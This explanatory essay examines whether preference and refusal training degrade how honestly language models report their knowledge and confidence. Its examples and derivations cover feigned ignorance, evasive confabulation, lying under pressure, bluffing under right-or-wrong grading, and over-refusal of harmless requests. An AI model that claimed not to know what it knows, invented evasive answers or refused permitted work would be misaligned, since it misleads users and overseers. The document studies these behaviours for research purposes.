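# Does Harmlessness and Refusal Training Change How Honestly AI Models Report What They Know?

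## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to give answers people like, avoid harmful content and refuse some requests. This further training turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. It may also affect how well the assistant reports what it knows, how sure it is and where its knowledge ends. Researchers have tried to find out whether it does, and which part of the training is responsible.

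### One question and five replies

Suppose someone asks a model what the poverty rate in the United States was in 2020. The subject is politically charged, but the answer can be checked. It was 11.4%, a figure *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses to illustrate its test of whether models lie under pressure. The model might reply in any of these ways.

| Reply | Kind of reply | Verdict |
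|---|---|---|
| "It was 11.4%." | Correct answer | Truthful and honest |
| "It was 15%, without any doubt." | Overconfident error | Untruthful; dishonest only in some cases |
| "I would rather not discuss poverty figures." | Open refusal | Merely unhelpful |
| "I don't know," from a model that does know | Feigned ignorance | Dishonest, and untrue as a statement about the model |
| "The government published no figure for 2020," from a model that knows the figure | Evasive confabulation, an invented answer in place of the true one | Untruthful and dishonest |

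The overconfident error is an honest mistake if the model learned the 15% figure from a bad source and nothing inside it points to another figure. If the model itself assigns 15% a low probability, the words "without any doubt" misreport its certainty, and the reply is dishonest about that even if 15% is its best guess. The open refusal is honest only if it gives no false reason. Feigned ignorance is common enough that *Refusal Steering* (2025), a study of how models refuse sensitive topics, lists it as a separate type of refusal.

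A model is truthful when its statements match the world and honest when they match what it internally represents as true. *Representation Engineering* (2023) makes the same distinction, dividing untruthful answers into capability failures, where the model has the fact wrong, and dishonesty, where it has the fact right but states something else. Ren and colleagues measure honesty by comparing a model's statement under pressure with its belief, meaning the answer it gives consistently when nobody pressures it. They count a mismatch as a lie and record evasion separately. They also compare the belief with the facts to measure accuracy. Across 27 models, accuracy correlated strongly with the amount of computing used in training (a rank correlation of 87%), while honesty tended to fall as computing increased (minus 60%).

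Helpfulness also has to be kept separate, because a model can score well on truth by saying very little. On *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the best model at the time gave true answers 58% of the time, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. Two more terms are therefore useful. Coverage is the share of questions a model answers instead of declining. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one.

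A model may decline to answer for more than one reason. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) surveys research on abstention, its term for any refusal to answer, and proposes that a system weigh whether the question has an answer, how confident the model is, and whether answering fits human values. A model that lacks the poverty figure and a model trained to avoid the topic may both decline, sometimes in the same words. Much of the difficulty in this field arises because the user sees the same behaviour in both cases.

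### How training proceeds, and where refusals enter

Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions or refuse them. All later training is called post-training. The Allen Institute for AI, which published the data for every stage of training its Olmo 3 family of models, pretrained them on about 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

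Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers by adjusting it to assign them a higher probability.

Preference training follows SFT. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the SFT model produces two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that scores each answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard assumption that the chance of people preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores, passed through an S-shaped curve. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a two-point lead means about 88%.

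The language model then trains against those scores. The RLHF objective is

maximise over θ:  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x) )

Here x is a prompt and y an answer to it. π_θ is the model in training, θ is its adjustable parameters, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability it gives to answer y after prompt x. E is the average over prompts from the training set and answers that the model itself generates. The reward model supplies the score r(x, y). The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model in training has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers generated by the model in training, and it equals zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. The number β sets the size of the penalty for this divergence, so a larger β keeps the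 model closer to the reference model even when moving away would earn more reward.

Nothing in this expression refers to truth. Accuracy matters to the training only so far as it raises r.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, it minimises

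−log σ( β · log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

where σ is the S-shaped curve again. In words, the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, always measured against the reference. Rafailov and colleagues also explain why anyone would want such training. A model should be aware of a misconception that half the public believes, without repeating it in half of its answers. Some gap between what a model has absorbed and what it says is therefore part of the purpose.

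Current practice has moved away from the textbook method. Ettinger and colleagues built many of their DPO pairs without human preferences, taking the preferred answer from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model. In the reinforcement learning stage, they dropped the KL term, which they called common practice, and relied heavily on rewards for results that a program can check, such as correct answers to math problems. Conclusions drawn from the formula above may not fully apply to models trained this way.

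Harmlessness training is the part of post-training whose examples or rewards penalise harmful content. Refusal training is the part of harmlessness training that teaches the model to decline. Both take place within the ordinary stages of post-training. In SFT, the model learns to imitate refusals or cautious replies to harmful requests. In preference data, the cautious reply is the preferred one, and in reinforcement learning, a grader rewards it. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, prompts from safety datasets made up 89,642 of about 2.27 million SFT prompts (4%) and 11,881 of 200,000 preference (DPO) prompts (6%). Its reinforcement learning data covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers also used safety data in reinforcement learning, at a fixed 5%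 of the mix.

Olmo 3 is a counterexample to the common shorthand that "RLHF makes models refuse". On its branch without long reasoning, nearly all of the drop in unsafe answers came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses, before preference training began. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracks the rate of unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests through the released stages. On this branch, the rate fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after SFT, rose after DPO and ended at 3.9%.

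### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual summary figure is expected calibration error (ECE), which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write as

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · | accuracy_m − confidence_m |

The evaluator sorts N answers into bins by confidence. Bin m holds n_m answers, and the formula takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, weights it by the bin's share of the answers and adds up the results. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

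| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.12, so confidence differs from accuracy by 12 percentage points on average. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, and this model is overconfident when its confidence is high and underconfident when it is low. A reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, shows both patterns.

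A model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence is useless for telling good answers from bad. The model above got 61 answers right, so it would have had an ECE of zero if it had claimed 61% confidence every time. Researchers therefore often report a second number, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (ties count half). The model in the table scores 0.62, while a model that always claims 61% scores 0.50, which is chance. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. The sum usually excludes refused questions, so a model that declines everything difficult can look well calibrated on the rest. This makes a calibration figure hard to interpret unless coverage is reported with it.

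Developers seldom publish either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public documentation of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

### Four signals of confidence

"Confidence" can refer to at least four measurable things. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, usually adjusted for length. Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. If 14 of 20 attempts give the answer "11.4%", agreement is 70%. Stated confidence is how sure the model says it is, as in "I am 90% sure". Behaviour covers hedging, expressing doubt and declining to answer.

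Token probability measures how likely a model is to produce a particular string of words in a particular context. The model may split its probability among "11.4%", "11.4 percent" and "roughly 11%", and the text before the answer matters a great deal. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four question sets, holding each answer fixed and changing only the preceding text. The average token score was 0.15 after a bare question, but 0.73 for the same answers after the prompt that had asked the model for a guess and a probability. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed whether token probability or stated confidence had the lower ECE. This matters when comparing a base model with its post-trained successor, because the two often need different prompts, and the effect of a different prompt can be mistaken for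 an effect of training.

Agreement across repeated answers measures how stable a model's answer is. A model with a firm misconception will give the same wrong answer twenty times out of twenty, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that consistency does not guarantee correctness.

A model's stated confidence is generated text, and the model can learn to produce it without learning to base it on anything. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of mostly small models, average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token probability on the same questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that claim near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The same paper cites work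 by Miao and Ungar in which stated confidence and actual calibration ran along perpendicular directions inside the model, which would explain how one can change without the other. Stated confidence is still partly consistent. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model's ratings of the same question-and-answer pairs on two separate runs correlated at 0.63. Readers also interpret verbal hedges differently. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people who see the word "possible" split between taking it as nearly 0% and nearly 50%.

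Behaviour is the signal users see most and the one refusal training changes directly. A model may decline because it is unsure or because the subject triggered a trained response, so a fall in coverage alone does not show whether calibration has changed.

### How researchers decide that a model knows something

Feigned ignorance and evasive confabulation both require the model to know the answer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, states that the concept of honesty has no operational meaning where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true. Researchers have three main ways to tell.

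The simplest way to test what a model knows is to ask it repeatedly and see whether it gives the right answer. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) sorts questions into known and unknown this way. Ren and colleagues ask three times in neutral terms, add two indirect questions where the answer is yes or no, and record "no belief" if the replies conflict. Repeated checks are needed because a single correct answer may be luck, and models that complete a sentence correctly can fail on a paraphrase of it. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) uses this weakness to question what "knowing" means for a model. Repeated questioning can also miss knowledge that never reaches the output.

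Another approach tests whether the model gives correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and defines knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. If the correct poverty rate, 11.4%, outscores nine of ten wrong figures, the model's knowledge of that rate is 0.9. This measure detects partial knowledge, but the result depends on which wrong answers the researcher includes and how the question is phrased. Refusal training can also make raw probabilities misleading. When probability shifts to "I can't help with that", less is left for every substantive answer, so the correct answer's probability can drop while the ranking, and presumably the knowledge, stays the same.

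The third method uses the model's internal activity. Researchers record the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it processes true and false statements. They then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe ranked answers better than any measure based on output probabilities in all three models they tested. The average improvement was 40%, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it in any of 1,000 attempts.

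That result depends on the probe reading truth and not something that merely accompanies it. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and applied them to negated versions. In some early layers, the probes got nearly all the negated statements wrong because they had learned to detect the presence or absence of "not". Probes in middle layers did better. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) finds that these internal signals degrade when only the surface wording changes. A more basic problem is that a probe can find information the model doesn't use, so *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires evidence that the model relies on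 a representation before calling it a belief. The case that a model is being dishonest is stronger when it also gives the correct answer under neutral questioning, in agreement with the probe.

### Three possible causes and the experiment that would separate them

Suppose a post-trained model gives a worse answer about poverty than its base model did. Preference training in general could be the cause, if people or reward models give higher ratings to confident, agreeable replies on any subject. Harmlessness data could be the cause, if it trains the model to avoid statements that sound unkind about a group. Refusal data could be the cause, if it trains the model to decline one sort of question about poor people and the model then declines another sort too. These causes have different remedies, so it matters which is responsible.

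Most available comparisons cannot isolate the effect of harmlessness training. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested four models before post-training, after SFT, and after either RLHF or DPO. Its results show the stage at which a change appears, but not whether helpfulness or harmlessness examples caused it, because the training data mixed both throughout. Comparisons of released checkpoints, such as the Olmo 3 stages, have the same problem because the data and the training objective change together.

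The experiment that would settle the matter starts from one base model and produces several versions of it, alike in everything but the data:

| Version | Ordinary preference data | Harmlessness data without refusals | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | No | No | No |
| Preferences | Yes | No | No |
| Preferences and harmlessness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Preferences and refusals | Yes | No | Yes |
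| Everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers would first establish which answers the base model knows, then ask every version the same sensitive and neutral questions and record accuracy, coverage and all four signals of confidence. If refusal data cause dishonesty, versions trained on refusals should more often claim ignorance or invent answers about facts the base model can supply. If the data only make models less helpful, coverage should fall, but the remaining answers should be as accurate and well calibrated as answers to the same questions were before refusal training.

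Some harmlessness data contain no refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trains models on refusal statements alone, on explanations of why a request is harmful, or on both. Models trained only on the explanations refused fewer harmless requests, whether the safety set held 256 examples or 2,048.

Recent work also shows how such an experiment can go wrong. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), three of five models trained only on refusals were refusing more than 80% of benign requests within ten training steps. Every version that learns to refuse therefore also needs harmless requests with proper answers, and the other versions need the same ones. Proportions matter as much as totals. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), the developers of a small Portuguese-language model added refusals without adding general data, and over-refusal nearly doubled as the general share fell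 from about 49% to 10.6%. They then varied only that share, keeping the base model and recipe fixed. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) keeps the total constant by using sets of 10,000 examples that are all safety, all general or half of each. Model size may also change the answer. Beam's developers enlarged the model they used to teach safe behaviour, from 100 to 501 billion parameters, while keeping the data and recipe the same, and over-refusal fell by almost half.

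The closest existing study to this design is *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026). The researchers trained one copy of a partly trained model on 500 million tokens of safety text and another copy on 500 million tokens of ordinary web text, then put both through identical SFT and DPO. They used three random seeds to separate real effects from chance. The two copies refused harmful requests at different rates. The same design would measure honesty if the harmful requests were replaced with questions like the one about the poverty rate.

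## What theory predicts about reward training, refusals and reported confidence

Until someone runs that experiment, the training objectives give some guidance. Pretraining and preference training optimise different quantities, and only the pretraining objective has a known mathematical link to calibration.

### Why a base model should be calibrated

Pretraining uses cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is large for confident mistakes. With natural logarithms, a token's loss is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 50% and 4.6 if the model gave it 1%. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, which makes it a "proper" loss.

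In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning from tokens to whole answers. They sample many answers to one question and group them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. They then take the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. This is the agreement signal with differences in wording removed.

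Suppose that on all the questions where this confidence is 70%, the favoured answer is right only 60% of the time. The model would improve if it took some probability away from every wording of the favoured answer whenever its confidence was 70%. If there is only one rival answer, moving from 70% to 60% lowers the average loss on those questions from 0.696 to 0.673. Pretraining repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce its loss, so a well-trained model should have no improvement this simple left to make.

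The paper's main theorem extends the example to any model, any way of grouping answers and any set of questions. It concerns rules of the same type, which raise or lower the favoured answer by an amount that depends only on the confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated on those questions exactly when no such rule would lower its loss. In a more robust version, the model is close to calibrated if and only if such rules could lower its loss only slightly. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) had earlier shown a similar two-way link for predictors in general.

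The theorem does not show that pretraining produces a model with no easy improvements left. Nakkiran and colleagues need two more steps to show that, and they say how much of each step they can prove.

| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| If a model can tell, before it starts writing, how its answers will divide by meaning, it can easily learn the correcting rules | Conjecture. The proof shows only that a small added circuit could carry out the rules, given the model's running confidence |
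| A base model has already made every correction that is easy to learn | Assumption, with a proof of a weaker, related claim |
| A model with no such correction left is calibrated, and a calibrated model has none left | Theorem |

The gap in the first row is that training may not find a circuit even if one could exist. This step requires the model to predict its own likely answer, not to identify the correct one. That condition fails when a model reasons at length before answering, because it cannot predict which answer it will reach. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration in that case, even from a base model.

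In support of the second row, Nakkiran and colleagues point out that language model developers track the loss on text held back from training and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point, which would explain why some classifiers are badly overconfident. The whole argument applies only to questions resembling the training data, so it does not cover *TruthfulQA*, whose questions were selected to target popular misconceptions.

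This kind of calibration does not make a base model truthful. A model that has never seen a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates is calibrated, but nearly every date it gives is wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They also describe a system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know". It makes no errors but fails their fairly weak test of calibration because it no longer imitates the distribution of text. So some departure from the base model's probabilities is desirable, and a loss of calibration after post-training is not in itself evidence of dishonesty.

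### What reward training does to the probabilities

The exact optimum of the RLHF objective takes only a few lines to derive. For a single prompt, write π(y) for the probability of answer y under the model in training, and define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β · log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective makes the π_ref terms cancel, leaving

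E[ r(y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = β · log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

Z does not depend on the model being trained, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the last term is zero. This happens only when π equals π*. Ideal RLHF therefore multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from this result, and it has the same optimum under their assumptions.

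Z drops out when comparing two answers, a and b:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ] · exp( ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β )

Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 70% and 30% to two answers, the reward model scores the first one point higher, and β is 0.5. The original odds are 70/30, or 2.33. Training multiplies them by exp(2), about 7.39, which gives odds of 17.2, or probabilities of about 94.5% and 5.5%. Training has added no information about the question, so if the first answer was right 70% of the time on questions like this, it still is, and the model's confidence is now about 24.5 percentage points too high.

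A reward for confident phrasing or an agreeable tone could produce such a gap. Even an accurate grader causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model cannot tell when its favoured answer is right. At 70% confidence, the favoured answer earns 0.7 points on average and the alternative earns 0.3. That difference of 0.4 is enough to raise the model's confidence to 84%.

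| Confidence before training, equal to accuracy | After, if the favoured answer always scores 1 point more | After, if right answers score 1 and wrong answers 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91.7% | 69.1% |
| 70% | 94.5% | 83.9% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 97.8% |

All of these figures use β = 0.5. The rows stay in the same order in both columns. A model distorted this evenly would have a worse calibration error but the same AUROC, and someone who knew the distortion could reverse it. If the reward gap instead varied from question to question for reasons unrelated to truth, such as topic or style, the ranking would also get worse, and no single correction would fix it.

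Sharpening can also make a model's preferences stronger than the human preferences it learned from. Under the standard assumption about preferences, a one-point reward gap means that 73% of people prefer the first answer. If the model starts from an even split, training with β = 0.5 makes it choose that answer 88% of the time. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call this "preference collapse" in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct.

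A smaller β makes the sharpening stronger. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-reward answers among those the reference model could produce. Olmo 3's developers dropped the KL term, which in effect sets β to zero. Real training ends before reaching that limit, so the formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

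The calibration argument does not apply to reward training, because the model no longer minimises a proper loss on the text of the answer. A change that would improve its calibration may lower its reward, in which case training does not favour the change. DPO does minimise a logarithmic loss, but on predictions of which answer a person prefers, so any calibration it encourages concerns preferences rather than facts. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect calibration after pretraining or supervised fine-tuning but see no reason to expect it after RLHF, DPO or reinforcement learning on checkable answers, though they do not rule it out. Their measurements broadly fit this prediction.

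### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Sharpening concerns how a model divides its probability among answers, but whether it should answer at all depends on the credit it gets for saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance.

Under such grading, declining is never the best choice, because it always scores zero, while at least one possible answer has some chance of scoring 1. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student who bluffs in an exam. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore one that has the same knowledge but declines. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual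 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which declined often and made far fewer errors.

The remedy is to make errors cost something. Give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1−t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the test designer wants to require. A model with probability p of being right can expect

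p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering. Multiplying by (1 − t) turns this into p − t, so answering beats declining exactly when p is greater than t.

With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (misprinted as 2 in the 2025 preprint). If a model is 60% sure, answering earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. If it is 80% sure, answering earns an average of 0.2 points, so it should answer. Under right-or-wrong grading, it should answer in both cases, and even when it is only 5% sure.

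The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. The model whose confidence rose from 70% to 94.5% in the earlier example would answer under this penalty, since 94.5% is above the 75% threshold, and would lose an average of 0.2 points per question. Preference training could therefore undermine a grading scheme designed to reward models for admitting ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues tested the incentive on four frontier models with a simple safeguard. The model answered each SimpleQA question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, the safeguard reduced accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a one-point penalty for errors, the same safeguard raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28. Even when the instructions announced a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models without the safeguard answered so often that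 they scored below zero, and they would have done better by declining every question.

The argument is mainly about how developers choose between models, but it applies directly to reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. Some recent systems train on the penalty, at either a fixed level or varying levels. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the fixed version. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the varying version harder to make work in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*.

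### What the same theory implies for refusals

None of these papers applies its results to refusals of harmful requests, so the predictions below are inferences, starting from how refusal training differs from training on factual questions. When a grader of factual questions gives credit for "I don't know", a model still gets a higher expected reward by answering if its answer is likely to be right, so the best policy depends on what the model knows. In refusal training the best policy usually doesn't depend on this, because a grader that penalises harmful content does so whether or not the content is accurate, and the reward for declining is the same whether or not the model knows the answer.

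Suppose this reward extends to the question about the US poverty rate in 2020. The reference model gives the right figure 63% of the time, gives a wrong one 27% of the time, and declines or says it does not know the other 10%. The grader scores both declining and saying "I don't know" one point higher than any figure, and β is again 0.5.

| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The correct figure, 11.4% | 63% | 38.4% |
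| A wrong figure | 27% | 16.5% |
| "I would rather not discuss that." | 4% | 18.0% |
| "I don't know." | 6% | 27.1% |

Coverage falls from 90% to 55%. Of the answers the model still gives, 70% are right, as before, because the reward treated every figure alike and so didn't change their relative probabilities. Refusal training should therefore first make the model less helpful, without changing the accuracy or calibration of its remaining answers.

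The last row of the table shows one way that training could reduce honesty. The model can supply the figure, but after training it claims ignorance more than four times as often. The grader rewarded this false excuse and an open refusal equally, and training amplified both in proportion to how often the reference model already used them. Scoring false claims of ignorance below open refusals would remove this effect, but the grader would need some way to tell what the model knows.

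Reward training can also produce evasive confabulation. Graders usually reward helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so an open refusal loses points for being unhelpful. An invented but inoffensive answer can then score highest, provided the grader does not notice that it is false. Suppose a true but unwelcome answer scores 0, a refusal 0.5 and a bland falsehood 1, and the reference model gives them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. At β = 0.5, the falsehood rises to 41% and the refusal to only 15%, while the truth falls to 44%. This outcome requires both a penalty on the true answer and a grader that cannot check facts. Theory cannot show how often real reward models meet those conditions.

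Models can also learn refusals by imitating examples, which is how Olmo 3's non-reasoning branch acquired most of its safe behaviour. This supervised fine-tuning uses the cross-entropy loss, so the argument for calibration still applies, but only to requests like those in the training set. Even then, if the example replies to a certain type of question say "I have no information about that", a perfectly calibrated model will say so as often as the examples do, whether or not it knows the answer.

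The theory predicts little about questions outside the training set. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a model can be calibrated on two kinds of question at once if it can easily tell them apart, but it may not be able to do so when a harmless question resembles a harmful one. The RLHF formula treats each prompt separately, so it cannot predict whether rewarding a model for refusing to explain how to make a weapon will change its answer to a question about poverty. That depends on how the model generalises, which has to be measured.

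Harmlessness enters this mathematics only through the reward r or the example replies, just as a preference for flattery, brevity or a confident tone does. A grader that prefers a pleasing falsehood about the user's essay to an unwelcome truth distorts the model's answers by the same formula as one that prefers a bland falsehood about poverty. Harmlessness training would damage honesty more than other preference training only if its reward gaps were larger, its graders were worse at noticing falsehoods, or its example refusals were more likely to contain claims of ignorance.

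## Calibration measured before and after preference training

There are theoretical reasons to expect base models to be calibrated, but none to expect them to stay calibrated after preference training. Researchers have been testing calibration at both stages since 2022, usually by comparing a base model with a post-trained version of the same model.

### The first measurements

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models, which had 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability of each answer letter. The largest models were well calibrated, even on *TruthfulQA*. Calibration became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

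A brief additional experiment tested a "helpful and harmless" model trained with RLHF from the same base models. Its calibration looked very poor, but a single temperature adjustment largely corrected it on three different sets of questions.

Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Kadavath and colleagues used T = 2.5. The model in the earlier example gives its favoured answer 94.5% and the alternative 5.5%, but is right only 70% of the time. At T = 2.5, its probabilities become about 76% and 24%, which keeps the same favoured answer and brings the confidence much closer to the accuracy.

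This temperature adjustment would be a perfect repair only if training had raised every probability to the power 2.5. Its success suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the model's confidence fairly evenly and preserved most of the model's information about its own accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature could not reverse.

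OpenAI published the best-known comparison a year later in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The comparison used a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards.

OpenAI's plot includes the probabilities of all four answer options, which makes overconfidence look smaller than it would if the plot included only the model's top choice. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and always assigns 100% to its top choice. Its calibration error is 0.20 when only top choices are counted, but 0.10 when all four options are. GPT-4's figure is therefore not directly comparable with the larger errors in some later studies.

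Post-trained models also differ greatly in calibration. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

### More than 650 tests on open models

These multiple-choice tests require only a single letter as an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues instead asked open-ended questions and measured how often a model's answers to the same question agreed in meaning. They ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets: grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and difficult factual questions (SimpleQA).

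For each question, the researchers showed the model five examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, in mathematics, step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. They collected 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1. Where simple text matching was not enough, they used another language model to group the answers by meaning.

| Model | Style of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
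| Base | Short or full sentence | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base | Reasoning first | Underconfident in mathematics |
| Post-trained | Short or full sentence | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Post-trained | Reasoning first | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as far larger ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured the probabilities of answer letters.

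An overconfident model's maximum calibration error depends on its accuracy. If a model gives the same answer all 50 times it is asked each question, its confidence is 100%, so its calibration error is the share of questions it gets wrong. The same overconfidence produces a larger error on a hard dataset like SimpleQA than on an easy one, so the size of the error alone doesn't show how much training has distorted a model.

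Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, but the comparison covers only one model family and one training recipe, and the training data changed along with the method.

### Can imitation training also harm calibration?

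Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* that supervised fine-tuning weakens calibration. They trained LLaMA-7B on one of two sets of instructions and replies: Alpaca, which an OpenAI model generated, or OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. They used the same amount of data from each set and went through it three times. They then measured token probabilities on ordinary text, on the names of people and things in Wikipedia passages, and on MMLU.

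Training on Alpaca harmed calibration more than training on OpenAssistant, whose replies were more varied. In almost every case, calibration got worse with each pass through the data. After one pass through OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, but further passes reversed the gain. The harm was much smaller with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. Further passes with LoRA often changed the calibration error by only about 0.001.

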